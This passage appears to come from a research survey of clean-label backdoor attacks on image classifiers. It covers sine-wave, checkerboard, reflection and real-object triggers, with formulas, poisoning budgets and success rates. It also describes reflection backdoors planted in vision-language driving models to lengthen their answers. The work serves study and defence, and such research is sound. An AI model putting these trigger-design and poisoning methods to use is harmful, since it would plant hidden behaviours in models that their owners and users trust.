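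Despite its "data-free" label, DFB needs a large outside dataset with pictures of the target class to compute its trigger, although Ma and colleagues also state that their outside data shares no classes with the victim's. The pictures have to be reasonably relevant, since triggers computed from Tiny-ImageNet had no significant effect on the traffic-sign data. The attacker still has to get altered images into the victim's training set. DFB's advantage over Narcissus is that the target-class images used to design the trigger can come from outside the victim's dataset. Yang and colleagues later used a fixed checkerboard pattern, which takes no surrogate or images to design.

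## Fixed geometric patterns: the sinusoidal signal and the checkerboard

Apart from the plain corner stamp, every attack so far has needed a trained network to compute the trigger, the changes to the poisoned images, or both. Two attacks need no such network and only add a fixed geometric pattern to some target-class images. Their success rates roughly show how much an attacker gains from a surrogate model.

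### A faint sine wave

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, used a sine wave that runs across the image. To the pixel at row i and column j they added

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

where m is the width of the image in pixels, f is the number of waves across it, and Δ is the strength in grey levels. Every row receives the same values, so the signal looks like soft vertical bands. With f = 6 on an image 32 pixels wide, each wave is just over five pixels long.

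The attacker in this setup knows nothing about the victim's network and needs only some of the target-class images. Barni and colleagues wanted the signal to be sufficient, but not necessary, for the network to predict the target class. The attacker therefore has to alter enough images for the network to learn the signal, but not so many that the network relies on the signal alone, as happened when Turner and colleagues stamped every image in a class.

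They chose the pattern by judgement to suit the data. Handwritten digits have a dark, nearly uniform background, so they used a ramp, v(i, j) = jΔ/m, which makes the image gradually brighter from left to right. A ramp is hard to detect in a textured photograph, so they used the sine wave for traffic signs.

The digit experiments used a ramp of strength 30 in training. With 40% of the target class altered, or about 2,400 images, the success rate was 69% to 91% across the four target digits reported. Doubling the ramp's strength at test time raised the range to 86% to 99%. With 20% of the class altered and no amplification, the success rate for one digit was only 23%, and the attack weakened rapidly when less than 20% was altered.

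The traffic-sign data had 16 classes with about 1,000 training images each. Barni and colleagues added a sine wave of strength 20 to 20% of the target class's images. The success rate ranged from 26% to 93%, depending on the target sign and the signal's strength at test time. These figures overstate the attack's success because they average over only the seven classes on which it worked best. There is also no clean-model control. Altering more images helped little. Barni and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the signal but often changed its prediction only when the signal was rather strong. Turner and colleagues found the same with their faint stamp.

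Other researchers have since used the sine wave on CIFAR-10. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), it had a success rate of 98.08% when half of the target class was altered and the signal strength was 40 in both training and testing. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025), it clearly beat the label-consistent attack with 1% of the data poisoned. That experiment used active learning, in which the model helps to choose its own training images, so it is not a direct replication. The sine wave therefore works when it is strong and appears on many images, but with 20 images and a strength of 10, Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.36%.

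### Measuring how far a trigger stands out

Barni and colleagues left the search for a better pattern to future work. Yang and colleagues tried to calculate the best one in their Checkerboard attack. They started from the idea that a network will easily learn a trigger that changes images in a way that natural images seldom vary.

To make this precise, they imagined adding the same pattern to every image and asked how well a linear classifier could tell the altered images from the originals. Let x be an image, δ a pattern with values between −1 and 1, and α its strength, so that the altered image is x̃ = x + αδ. A linear classifier reduces each image to one number, w · x, using a fixed set of weights w. The Fisher discriminant ratio compares the gap between the two groups with the spread inside them:

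J(w) = (mean of w · x̃ − mean of w · x)² / (variance of w · x̃ + variance of w · x)

Adding the pattern shifts the mean by α(w · δ) and leaves the variance unchanged. If Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together, the ratio for the best possible weights is

max J = (α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

For a fixed strength, the best trigger has the largest δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they tend to be bright or dark together. Brightening both, with δ = (1, 1), gives δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 2/1.9, or about 1.05. Brightening one and darkening the other, with δ = (1, −1), gives 2/0.1 = 20. The two changes are the same size, but the second gives a value 19 times higher because it creates a difference between pixels that are normally similar.

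Yang and colleagues give two reasons for using a linear classifier even though the victim's network is not linear. Most image networks begin with a linear step, so a pattern that stands out there should be available to all later layers. A linear classifier also favours a consistent pattern, which training can easily exploit.

### Why the signs alternate

Calculating Σ would require the victim's training data. Yang and colleagues instead made a general assumption about photographs, which is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. They also limited the trigger to changes in brightness, so that it is the same in the red, green and blue channels. If gᵢ is the pattern's value at pixel i, they replaced δᵀΣ⁻¹δ with

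E(g) = λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

The first sum covers every pair of horizontally or vertically neighbouring pixels, the second covers every pixel, and λ and β are positive constants. The squared differences replace Σ⁻¹. If neighbouring pixels are usually similar, a pattern in which they differ sharply lies in a direction where photographs vary little.

A grid of two by two pixels has four neighbouring pairs, two horizontal and two vertical. The first sum, which can be called the neighbour energy, comes out as follows for three simple patterns:

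- If all four pixels are +1, no pair differs and the energy is 0.
- If the top row is +1 and the bottom row is −1, the two vertical pairs each differ by 2. Each contributes 2² = 4, so the energy is 8.
- If the signs alternate like the squares of a chessboard, all four pairs differ by 2 and the energy is 16.

The second sum is 4 in every case, so it does not affect the ranking.

The proof for a full-sized image works in the same way. Values lie between −1 and 1, so no pair can contribute more than 4 and no pixel can add more than 1 to the second sum. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere at once, because the squares of a grid can alternate between two colours without any neighbours matching. No pattern can score higher, and the only other one that scores as high is the same checkerboard with its signs reversed. With rows u and columns v numbered from zero, the trigger is

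g(u, v) = (−1)^(u+v)

This holds for any positive λ and β, even if some neighbouring pairs are weighted more heavily than others. The attacker therefore has only the strength to tune.

The answer depends on which neighbours the sum includes. Diagonal neighbours on a checkerboard have the same sign, so including them would add nothing to its sum. On a large image, one-pixel stripes have a larger sum than the checkerboard once a diagonal pair has more than about half the weight of a horizontal or vertical pair. Yang and colleagues chose the four-neighbour version because it is the simplest one that treats the horizontal and vertical directions equally.

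The calculation also ignores clipping. A white pixel cannot get brighter, so part of the trigger disappears on very bright or dark images. Yang and colleagues show that the checkerboard remains the best pattern if clipping affects every pixel position in the same way on average. Without that assumption, the best pattern depends on the images.

### Results with few poisons

In the main experiments, the victim was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and the attacker added the checkerboard to randomly chosen target-class images. Each result is an average of five runs.

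| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Trigger strength | Success rate | Success rate with 1.5 times the strength at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 10/255 | 95.72% | 99.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 10/255 | 96.39% | 99.48% |
| CelebA, eight classes | 20 | 0.04% | 10/255 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 520 | 40% | 16/255 | 83.76% | 98.14% |

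Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. The target class made little difference, since the lowest success rate for any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was 90.35%. Yang and colleagues also tested the trigger on clean models. The success rate there was 5.20% on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.1% on the other datasets, so almost all of the attack's success comes from the backdoor.

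With a single poisoned image among the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, Checkerboard had a success rate of 74.41%, which rose to 95.87% when the trigger strength at test time was 15/255. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of clean-label attacks, in which the network ignores a trigger on an image it can already classify. There is no known independent replication of Checkerboard, and this result most needs one.

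These results suggest that an attacker may not need a surrogate model, at least for small images. The checkerboard poisons are also quick to generate. Yang and colleagues produced all of them for each dataset in less than a tenth of a second, whereas most attacks that use a surrogate took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds.

The ImageNet result is less impressive because an attacker has to control 40% of the target class. The attack is also sensitive to small changes in the number of poisoned images and in strength. The success rate fell from 83.76% with 520 poisoned images to 59.23% with 460, and it was 50.34% with 520 images at a strength of 12/255.

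Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to high resolution and rich texture, which can hide a fine pattern. They suggest that the attack works so well on CelebA because faces are smoother. In one version of their paper, they poisoned the target-class images with the simplest backgrounds first and reported a success rate above 94% on the ImageNet subset with 600 images. The neighbour energy does not predict this difficulty, because it is higher for larger images, which have more neighbouring pairs.

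The attack worked on other convolutional networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with success rates from 89.09% on MobileNetV3 to 98.83% on DenseNet-121. It was weaker on transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. With 20 poisons, the success rate was 50.23% on CCT, a compact transformer, and 35.77% on ViT-Small. With 100 poisons, the rates rose to 76.06% and 53.58%. With 100 poisons and double the trigger strength at test time, they reached 99.89% and 94.58%.

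Transformers need a lot of data when trained from scratch, and ViT-Small's clean accuracy was only about 84%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model that learns the classes poorly also learns the trigger poorly. Their fine-tuning tests fit this explanation. They took three networks pretrained on all of ImageNet and fine-tuned all their parameters on the poisoned 100-class subset. The attack success rate was 79.21% on Swin-T, a transformer, compared with 82.13% and 84.51% on two convolutional networks. Transformers are therefore not especially resistant once they have had enough training. However, the pretraining data already included the same 100 classes, so the test does not cover the common case of adapting a network to new classes.

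### Eight patterns under the same conditions

The checkerboard's high success rates don't show that it works for the reason given. To test that explanation more directly, Yang and colleagues compared eight patterns on CIFAR-10, each with 20 poisoned images and a strength of 10/255 in training and testing. They calculated two of the patterns from the covariance of all 50,000 training images instead of assuming smoothness. The neighbour energies in the table come from counting pairs on a 32-by-32 grid.

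| Pattern | Neighbour energy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random values between −1 and 1, different in each colour channel | – | 0.64% |
| Random choice of −1 or +1 at each pixel | about 3,968 | 4.15% |
| Calculated from the data, colours free to differ | – | 10.23% |
| Calculated from the data, brightness only | – | 93.48% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 84.01% |
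| Checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks | 3,840 | 33.93% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 7,936 | 95.72% |

The pattern with the highest energy did best, as predicted. The brightness-only pattern calculated from real data also looks like a slightly irregular checkerboard and works almost as well. This supports the smoothness assumption, at least for CIFAR-10. An attacker gains nothing from having the whole training set, because the smoothness assumption leads to a pattern just as good.

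Energy poorly predicts the success rates of patterns below the top one. Four of the patterns have about half the checkerboard's energy, yet their success rates range from 4.15% to 84.01%. Horizontal and vertical stripes have exactly the same energy, but their success rates differ by 26 percentage points, which the theory does not explain. Random signs have the same energy as stripes on average but barely work, possibly because a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, and a regular pattern triggers the same response everywhere while random signs do not.

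The pattern with free colours had a success rate of 10.23%, compared with 93.48% for the brightness-only pattern. It comes from maximising the original Fisher ratio on real data, without the restriction to brightness. Removing a restriction can only raise the maximum, so its Fisher ratio should be at least as high as that of the brightness-only pattern. The search may not have found the best pattern, but this is unlikely to account for such a large difference. The restriction to brightness is therefore essential to the attack, and an attacker relying on the Fisher ratio alone would have chosen a bad trigger.

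With f = 6 and the same peak strength, the sine wave's neighbour energy on a 32-by-32 image is about 600, or one thirteenth of the checkerboard's. The sine wave changes gradually across each row and not at all down the columns, so it is much closer to how photographs naturally vary. However, a coarser pattern survives blurring better than a one-pixel checkerboard, which helps the attacker.

### From standing out to being learned

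The proof shows that the checkerboard maximises E(g), but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee the highest success rate after training. The Fisher ratio describes a classifier that only separates marked images from unmarked ones, with a mark on every image in one group. The victim's network is trained to tell airplanes from birds, and 20 of its training images carry the mark.

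The calculation does not use class labels. It would produce the same trigger for a dirty-label attack, so it cannot explain how the checkerboard overcomes the difficulty specific to clean-label poisoning.

Data augmentation creates another gap between the proof and the experiments. Flipping a 32-pixel-wide image left to right, or shifting it by one pixel, swaps the +1s and −1s of a checkerboard. If training uses each version half the time, the two cancel out on average. The marked and unmarked images then have equal means, the Fisher ratio is zero, and a linear classifier like the one in the derivation cannot use the pattern. A convolutional network can still learn the trigger under ordinary augmentation because it is nonlinear and can learn to respond to rapid alternation whichever sign comes first.

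Independent support for the starting idea comes from Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They analysed simple classifiers trained on two classes of poisoned data, so their calculation includes both the labels and the training. For one common loss function, they proved that a trigger v of fixed length affects the classifier only through

vᵀ(rI + τC)⁻¹v

where C is the covariance of the data, I is the identity matrix, and r and τ are positive constants. The larger this quantity, the more the classifier relies on the trigger, and it is largest when v points in the direction in which the data vary least. Apart from the added term rI, this is the same measure that Yang and colleagues derived from the Fisher ratio. Flynn and colleagues found the same tendency in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. Their attack changes the labels, however, so the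 trigger does not have to compete with features that already support the label.

They also found that a stronger trigger in the training data can weaken the attack. When they held the test-time strength fixed and increased the training strength, the success rate rose to a peak and then fell. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that they stop influencing the parameters.

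The Checkerboard results partly agree. On CIFAR-10, with a test-time strength of 10/255, the success rate was 95.92% when the training images carried the trigger at 4/255 and 95.72% when they carried it at 10/255. The attacker could therefore have made the poisoned images much less conspicuous without lowering the success rate. On the ImageNet subset, however, with a test-time strength of 24/255, raising the training strength from 12/255 to 16/255 increased the success rate from 89.21% to 98.14%.

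## Reflections in glass as a trigger: Refool

A checkerboard pattern on a photograph looks like tampering, so Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, looked for a trigger with an innocent explanation. Their attack, Refool, overlays a faint second photograph on some target-class images, as if the photographer had taken them through a window, and leaves the labels unchanged. As with the sine wave and the checkerboard, the attacker doesn't compute a perturbation, but does train surrogate models to find which photographs make the best reflections.

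### Simulating a reflection

A camera pointed at a window records light from the scene behind the glass plus light that the glass reflects. Liu and colleagues describe the result as

x_adv = x + x_R ⊗ k

Here x is the clean image and x_R is the photograph that plays the part of the reflected scene. The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, and the kernel k is the list of weights. They use three kinds of kernel for three physical situations:

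- The reflected scene is in focus along with the main one. The kernel reduces to a single number α, the intensity of the reflection, which they draw at random between 0.05 and 0.4.
- The reflected scene is out of focus because it is nearer to the camera or further away than the main subject. The kernel is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights that blurs the reflection, with a width σ between 1 and 5 pixels.
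- The glass is thick enough to produce a double image, because both of its surfaces reflect light. The kernel has two peaks and produces two copies of the photograph, 3 to 8 pixels apart, with α between 0.15 and 0.35.

In the first case, each pixel depends on only one pixel of the reflected photograph. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the clean image has the value 0.5, the reflected photograph has the value 0.8 and α is 0.3. The new value is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74. For a double image, suppose the two copies have weights of 0.2 and 0.1, and the photograph has the value 0.8 at this point and 0.4 five pixels away. The new value is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.70.

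A reflection can only add light. For a pixel already at 0.9, the first calculation gives 1.14. White is 1, so the pixel is stored as 1 and part of the reflection is lost. Reflections therefore show up best on dark areas, as they do in real windows.

The change of 0.24 in the first example is about 61 grey levels, nearly four times the 16/255 limit in many of the earlier attacks. Most pixels change much less. On 500 Chinese traffic-sign images, the mean squared change was 75.30, or a root-mean-square change of about 8.7 grey levels, compared with about 14 for the sine wave and 17 for the label-consistent attack. The attacker relies on an inspector mistaking the places where the change is visible for an ordinary reflection.

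### Choosing the photographs

Any photograph can serve as the reflected scene, but some work better than others. Liu and colleagues took 5,000 candidates from PascalVOC, a public collection of everyday photographs, and searched for the best 200. They ran the search on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, with a ResNet-34 network. It works as follows:

1. Give every candidate a score of 1 and pick 200 at random.
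2. Add these reflections to randomly chosen training images and train a network on the result.
3. Add each of the 200 reflections to a set of validation images, which the network has not trained on, and count how many the network assigns to the target class. This count is the reflection's new score.
4. Give every untested candidate the median score. Keep the 200 candidates with the highest scores and return to step 2.

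Untested candidates receive the median score, so they replace reflections that scored below it, while those that scored above it stay for another round.

The algorithm printed in the supplement, Liu and colleagues' *Reflection Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, would not quite do this. It takes the median of all 5,000 scores. At least 4,800 of these are still 1 after the first round, so the median is also 1, and a reflection would be replaced only if it sent no validation image to the target class. Liu and colleagues presumably meant the median of the 200 tested scores. The printed algorithm also draws the images to alter from the whole training set. The attack itself alters only images from the target class, and the search needs the same restriction, because otherwise nothing would connect the reflections with that class.

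The search takes a lot of computation because each round involves training a network, but Liu and colleagues ran it only once. They then used the same 200 photographs to attack models for Belgian traffic signs, Chinese traffic signs, celebrity faces and ImageNet photographs. The attacker here transfers a set of photographs selected by trial and error, rather than computed pixel changes as in Sleeper Agent and Silent Killer.

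### Results

Liu and colleagues added reflections to 20% of the target class's training images. At test time they added reflections from the selected set to images of other classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Network | Accuracy without poisoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German signs) | 13 | 4,772 | ResNet-34 | 87.40% | 91.67% |
| BelgiumTSC (Belgian signs) | 11 | 3,556 | ResNet-34 | 99.89% | 85.70% |
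| CTSRD (Chinese signs) | 22 | 2,028 | ResNet-34 | 97.11% | 91.70% |
| PubFig (celebrity faces) | 60 | 5,181 | ResNet-34 | 91.31% | 81.30% |
| ImageNet subset | 12 | 12,406 | ResNet-34 | 91.78% | 82.11% |
| ImageNet subset | 12 | 12,406 | DenseNet-121 | 93.01% | 75.16% |

Reusing the photographs did not obviously weaken the attack. The success rate on the Chinese signs, which were not used in the search, was as high as on the German ones. The rates for faces and ImageNet photographs were about ten points lower, but these datasets differ from the traffic signs in many other ways. Replacing ResNet-34 with DenseNet-121 on the ImageNet subset lowered the success rate by seven points. One pair of networks is not enough to tell whether the reflections suit ResNet-34 especially well or DenseNet-121 is harder to attack.

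On GTSRB, Liu and colleagues also tried other target classes. The success rate was between 87.98% and 91.81% for all five, but the effect on clean accuracy varied more. With the target class from the main experiment, accuracy fell from 87.40% to 86.30%. With two of the others, it fell to 81.75% and 81.29%, a loss of about six points. If the 13 classes were equally common in the test set, misclassifying every image of one class would lower accuracy by at most 7.7 points, so a six-point loss could mean that the model had nearly stopped recognising the target class. The loss could also be spread across all the classes, and the overall accuracies don't show which happened. Either way, an owner who knew roughly what accuracy to expect might notice.

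These success rates are high for an attack that does nothing else to the images, and far above those of the plain corner stamp. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, place Refool among the clean-label attacks that depend on a strong, specially designed trigger, rather than those that suppress the image's own features. But Refool may do both, since a reflected photograph of a bus partly hides a traffic sign and adds unrelated edges and shapes. This may make the image harder to classify, much as Turner and colleagues' perturbations do, and so push the network towards using the reflection. A reflection also covers far more of the image than a corner stamp, which could matter just as much.

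Liu and colleagues also examined the backdoored networks with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image areas that contributed most to a prediction. With the label-consistent attack and the sine wave, the highlighted area moved away from the object or broke up into stripes, but with Refool it moved only slightly. They present this as further evidence of stealth, since the heat map would still appear to highlight the right part of the image to someone who checked it.

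The published illustration covers one face and one traffic sign, so it does not show how often this happens. A heat map also cannot separate two things in the same place, so if a reflection lies across the sign, the network may be responding to the reflection even though the map highlights the sign.

### What "natural" means here

The trigger is natural in the sense that reflections are common in photographs, but Liu and colleagues tested only reflections they had added digitally, not ones photographed through real glass. Real glass slightly dims the scene behind it, which the formula ignores, and the strength of a real reflection depends on the lighting on both sides of the glass. To attack a camera in use, someone would have to put a pane of glass in front of it and light a suitable scene at the right angle.

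The reflected photographs were also unusual, because they had been chosen in a search for effective triggers. Liu and colleagues measured success with reflections from the same 200 photographs, so their success rates do not apply to whatever a window happens to reflect. The search starts from a random set, and one of the paper's curves begins there, but they give no number for that point.

They also did not run the clean-model control, and some evidence suggests that reflections can mislead an unpoisoned model. The supplement shows three real photographs with reflections that a classifier got wrong, including a black bear that it labelled a rocking chair with 82% confidence. These come from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, so they do not show how often reflections cause errors, or even that reflections caused these three. *Adversarial Catoptric Light*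 (2022) offers stronger evidence that light alone can mislead an unpoisoned classifier. Its coloured light patterns, optimised to mislead classifiers, caused errors on 87.9% of images in digital tests and 83.5% in an outdoor test with street signs.

Refool has to produce the target class, though, which is harder than causing just any error. On GTSRB, the search could have favoured photographs that already pushed a network's predictions towards the target sign, because the scores count every image classified as the target, whatever the cause. That advantage should not carry over to the other datasets, since there is no particular reason why a photograph that pushes predictions towards one German traffic sign would also push them towards one celebrity out of sixty. The 81.30% success rate on PubFig therefore probably comes mostly from poisoning.

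This reasoning assumes that Liu and colleagues counted only images assigned to the target class, which is how the paper defines success. In the instructions published with their code, the success rate is 1 minus the model's accuracy on images with reflections, so any wrong answer counts as a success. In the example results, a backdoored GTSRB model classified four other signs with 85% to 97% accuracy without reflections and 2% to 12% with them. This looser measure gives success rates of 88% to 98% with reflections, but it would also give rates of 3% to 15% without them. If the rates in the paper were calculated the same way, they would include errors unrelated to the target class. According to the instructions, results also vary with the network's starting point and the optimisation method, and this instability is a problem for future work.

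### Tests by other researchers

Yu and colleagues ran the independent test closest to the original, keeping the labels correct. They altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 10% of the target class, and attacked a ResNet-18. The reflection trigger's success rate was 54% in one setting and 90% in another. They list it among the attacks that need a larger disturbance than their own. The result supports the claim that reflections can work as a clean-label trigger, on much smaller images than Liu and colleagues used and with half the share of the target class altered.

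Other results reported as "Refool" may come from a different attack. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software toolkit for backdoor research, classifies Refool as clean-label and sample-specific, meaning that the trigger varies from image to image. In another toolkit, BackdoorBench, the documentation for *attack.Refool* describes a version built on the code for *BadNets*, with a setting for how to modify the labels. A benchmark that uses this version with relabelled images measures how easily a network learns reflections in general, without the difficulty of correct labels.

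Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) changed the attack further in *TrojanZoo*. Their attacker trains the model to assign triggered images of every class to the target class, so this is not clean-label poisoning. They also confined the reflection to a small patch. With a faint 3-by-3-pixel patch, the attack succeeded 52.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 42.8% on CIFAR-100. On ten ImageNet classes at full resolution, an opaque 3-by-3 patch worked 94.6% of the time, while a faint 7-by-7 patch worked 11.2% of the time, about the same as guessing.

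Those low rates suggest that a small reflection makes a weak trigger, but they are not evidence against the original attack, in which the reflection covers the whole image. When Pang and colleagues enlarged the patch on CIFAR-10 from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels, the success rate rose by less than ten points for most attacks but by more than thirty for the reflection. A few pixels cut from a photograph have no consistent pattern for the network to learn, whereas a *BadNets* stamp looks the same on every image, whatever its size.

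### Reflections in driving models

*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from Refool's, used reflections as triggers against vision-language models, which produce written answers to written questions about images, in this case driving scenes. The attack aimed to delay the answer by making it longer while leaving its content correct.

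They used DriveLM, a dataset whose examples each contain pictures from six cameras around a car. In 10% of the training examples, they blended a faint reflection into the front camera's picture, using Refool's formula with an intensity between 0.1 and 0.3. They also added either a promise to tell a funny story first or a notice that the model needed updating to the answers in those examples, which makes the attack closer to dirty-label poisoning. An update notice has no connection to the street scene, so the model can predict it only from the reflection.

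They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters and LLaMA-Adapter with 7 billion, using one of six kinds of reflected object at a time. They counted an attack as successful when the answer began with the added text. Depending on the object and the text, the success rate ranged from 13% to 43% for LLaMA-Adapter and from 0% to 46% for Qwen2-VL. With a reflected person, Qwen2-VL never produced the funny story but produced the update notice 36% of the time.

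The attack needed a lot of poisoned data, even though it also changed the answers in the poisoned examples. With a reflected bicycle as the trigger, the attack's success rate on LLaMA-Adapter rose from 3% when 5% of the training examples carried the trigger to 71% when 20% did. With a reflected car, it rose from 1% to 61%.

The practical harm is less certain. Liu, Wang and colleagues used answer length as a stand-in for delay. In their example, a reflected motorbike with the funny-story text raised the average length from 177 words to 229. A model whose answers already averaged 177 words would be a poor choice for split-second decisions even without a backdoor.

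The study's successes are evidence, missing from the Refool experiments, that a model can learn to treat a reflection as a trigger. A reflection might make a clean model mistake a stop sign for another sign, but a clean model would hardly ever begin an answer with this particular update notice, so its rate must be close to zero. The successes do not show that a model would learn the trigger from clean-label data, because the study changed the answers.

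### Whether ordinary reflections could set off the backdoor

A natural-looking trigger may also occur by accident. If someone photographs a traffic sign through a windscreen, the reflection might make a backdoored model output the target class with no attacker present. This depends on whether the model has learned to respond to reflections in general or only to the particular photographs in the selected set.

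The size of the Chinese traffic-sign dataset suggests that the network's response to reflections is fairly general. The dataset has 2,028 training images in 22 classes, or about 92 per class, so poisoning 20% of an average class alters about 18 images. If each poisoned image carried one reflection, the network saw at most about 18 of the 200 selected photographs during training. Liu and colleagues drew on all 200 at test time, so most of the test reflections would have been new to the network, yet the attack succeeded 91.70% of the time. The inference is uncertain because the target class may be larger than average, and the count of 2,028 may exclude extra copies of images that Liu and colleagues made before adding reflections. The 200 photographs may also have something in common, since the same search picked them all.

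Liu, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-Adapter with one kind of reflected object and tested it with others. A model trained on reflected bicycles also responded strongly to reflected motorbikes, and vice versa. Objects that looked little like the one used in training sometimes triggered the backdoor too, but much less often. The researchers conclude that the model had partly learned to respond to unusual reflections in general.

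The response also carried over to other cameras. In one test, a model trained with reflections in the front camera's picture gave the long answer 43% of the time when the reflection appeared there and 37% of the time when it appeared in the rear camera's picture. But models trained with reflections in the rear camera's picture responded very little to reflections in the front camera's picture.

These reflections were still digital overlays of clear objects. A real windscreen often reflects the dashboard or the sky, which resemble none of the six kinds of object tested. The results make accidental activation plausible but do not show how often it would happen.

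If a backdoored model responded to reflections in general, an attacker could use any convenient reflection as the trigger, but the backdoor would also be easier to discover. An owner whose test images included some photographs taken through glass would see the model assign them all to the same class, whereas a model with a checkerboard backdoor would behave normally on such images. A model that responded only to particular reflections would avoid this risk, but the attacker would then have to reproduce one of those reflections in front of the camera. Liu and colleagues could have measured where Refool falls between these extremes by testing a finished backdoored model with the 4,800 candidate photographs that they did not select.

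## Real objects and facial attributes as triggers

Reproducing one of Refool's reflections in front of a working camera would take some setup. An ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses or a tennis ball, is easier to use because an attacker can wear it or place it in view of the camera, and it attracts no attention. Zeng and colleagues did something similar by showing their patch on a phone screen, but a bystander might notice the odd pattern.

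Researchers had already used sunglasses and other accessories as triggers, but only with wrong labels, so a photograph of one person in sunglasses was labeled with another person's name. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) kept every label correct and added faint noise to the training photographs instead of including the trigger object.

### Why an object is harder to learn than a stamp

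A digital stamp has the same pixels every time, so a network can memorise it. The size, lighting and position of a real object, such as a tennis ball next to a cat, can vary from one photograph to the next. The network has to learn what the ball looks like in general, or the backdoor will work only in photographs like the ones in the training data.

Dao and colleagues compared two dirty-label attacks, one that pasted a digital picture of the trigger object onto the training images and one that used photographs of the real object. For each attack, they fine-tuned a pretrained network on the poisoned data and tested it on photographs of the real object. With sunglasses as the trigger, the attack success rate was 17.3% for the pasted picture and 99.5% for the real photographs. With a phone lying near a cat, the rates were 1.2% and 56.4%.

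### Putting the object into the noise

The attack is source-specific, like Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent. In Dao and colleagues' example, an employee puts on a special pair of sunglasses and the face-recognition system classifies him as the chief executive. The attacker has the training data, knows the victim's architecture, and has photographs of the employee wearing the sunglasses. The victim starts from a pretrained network and retrains only the last layer or fine-tunes all the parameters.

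A dirty-label attacker would add the sunglasses photographs to the training data under the chief executive's name. Dao and colleagues instead alter real photographs of the chief executive so that training on them has much the same effect. They treat this as dataset distillation, which compresses what a network would learn from one dataset into a smaller one. They try three ways of measuring how close the two effects are.

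Feature matching compares the network's internal descriptions of the two sets of images. If the x̃ᵢ are K photographs of the source class with the object and the xⱼ + δⱼ are M altered photographs of the target class, the attacker minimises

‖(1/K) Σ φ(x̃ᵢ) − (1/M) Σ φ(xⱼ + δⱼ)‖²

Hidden Trigger also matches features, but it pairs each poison with one particular image. Suppose two photographs of the trigger have the features (4, 0) and (0, 4), perhaps because one is bright and the other dark. Hidden Trigger would push one poison towards each point. Feature matching only requires the poisons to have the same average as the photographs, (2, 2), so poisons at (3, 1) and (1, 3) match exactly. This gives more weight to what the photographs have in common than to the quirks of each one.

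Gradient matching uses the same cosine measure as Sleeper Agent, but with photographs of the real object instead of images with a digital patch. Dao and colleagues changed the loss used to compute the attacker's gradient to max(F_s − F_t, −k), where F_s and F_t are the network's scores for the source and target classes. Minimizing this loss raises the target class's score relative to the source's until the target leads by k.

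Parameter matching compares where training leads. Let θ be the surrogate's current parameters, θ_m the parameters after m further steps on the mislabelled photographs, and θ₁(δ) the parameters after a single step on the poisons. The attacker minimises

‖θ_m − θ₁(δ)‖² / ‖θ_m − θ‖²

The ratio is 1 if the step on the poisons changes nothing, and 0 if that one step covers the whole distance that the mislabelled photographs cover in m steps.

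All three methods need a surrogate that behaves like the victim's network. Dao and colleagues periodically retrained theirs on the current poisons, as Souri and colleagues had done. They also combined several surrogates, saved copies of the surrogate at different stages of training, and computed the noise on all the copies so that the poisons would influence the victim both early and late in its training.

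A strict limit on how much each pixel can change tends to leave fine-grained noise that is easy to see on a face. Some tests therefore replaced the limit with a penalty on changes above it and on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

### Results on faces and animals

No suitable dataset existed, so Dao and colleagues took their own photographs. Ten volunteers posed for 3,344 clean pictures and 9,790 pictures with one of seven accessories. The team then added pictures of 90 celebrities from PubFig, for a total of 12,675 clean images of 100 people. The animal dataset has 14,081 clean images of 46 species, and 1,406 pictures of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. It is the harder test because a ball can be anywhere in the picture, unlike sunglasses, which always sit in the same place on a face.

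They altered 10% of the target class, or 26 to 30 images, which is less than 0.3% of the training set. The perturbation budget was 16/255. Each rate is an average of three runs on one randomly chosen pair of source and target classes.

| Trigger | What the victim retrains | Wrong labels, real photographs | Parameter matching | Gradient matching | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Last layer | 99.3% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
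| Sunglasses | Everything | 99.5% | 65.8% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | Last layer | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Fake beard | Everything | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | Last layer | 89.9% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
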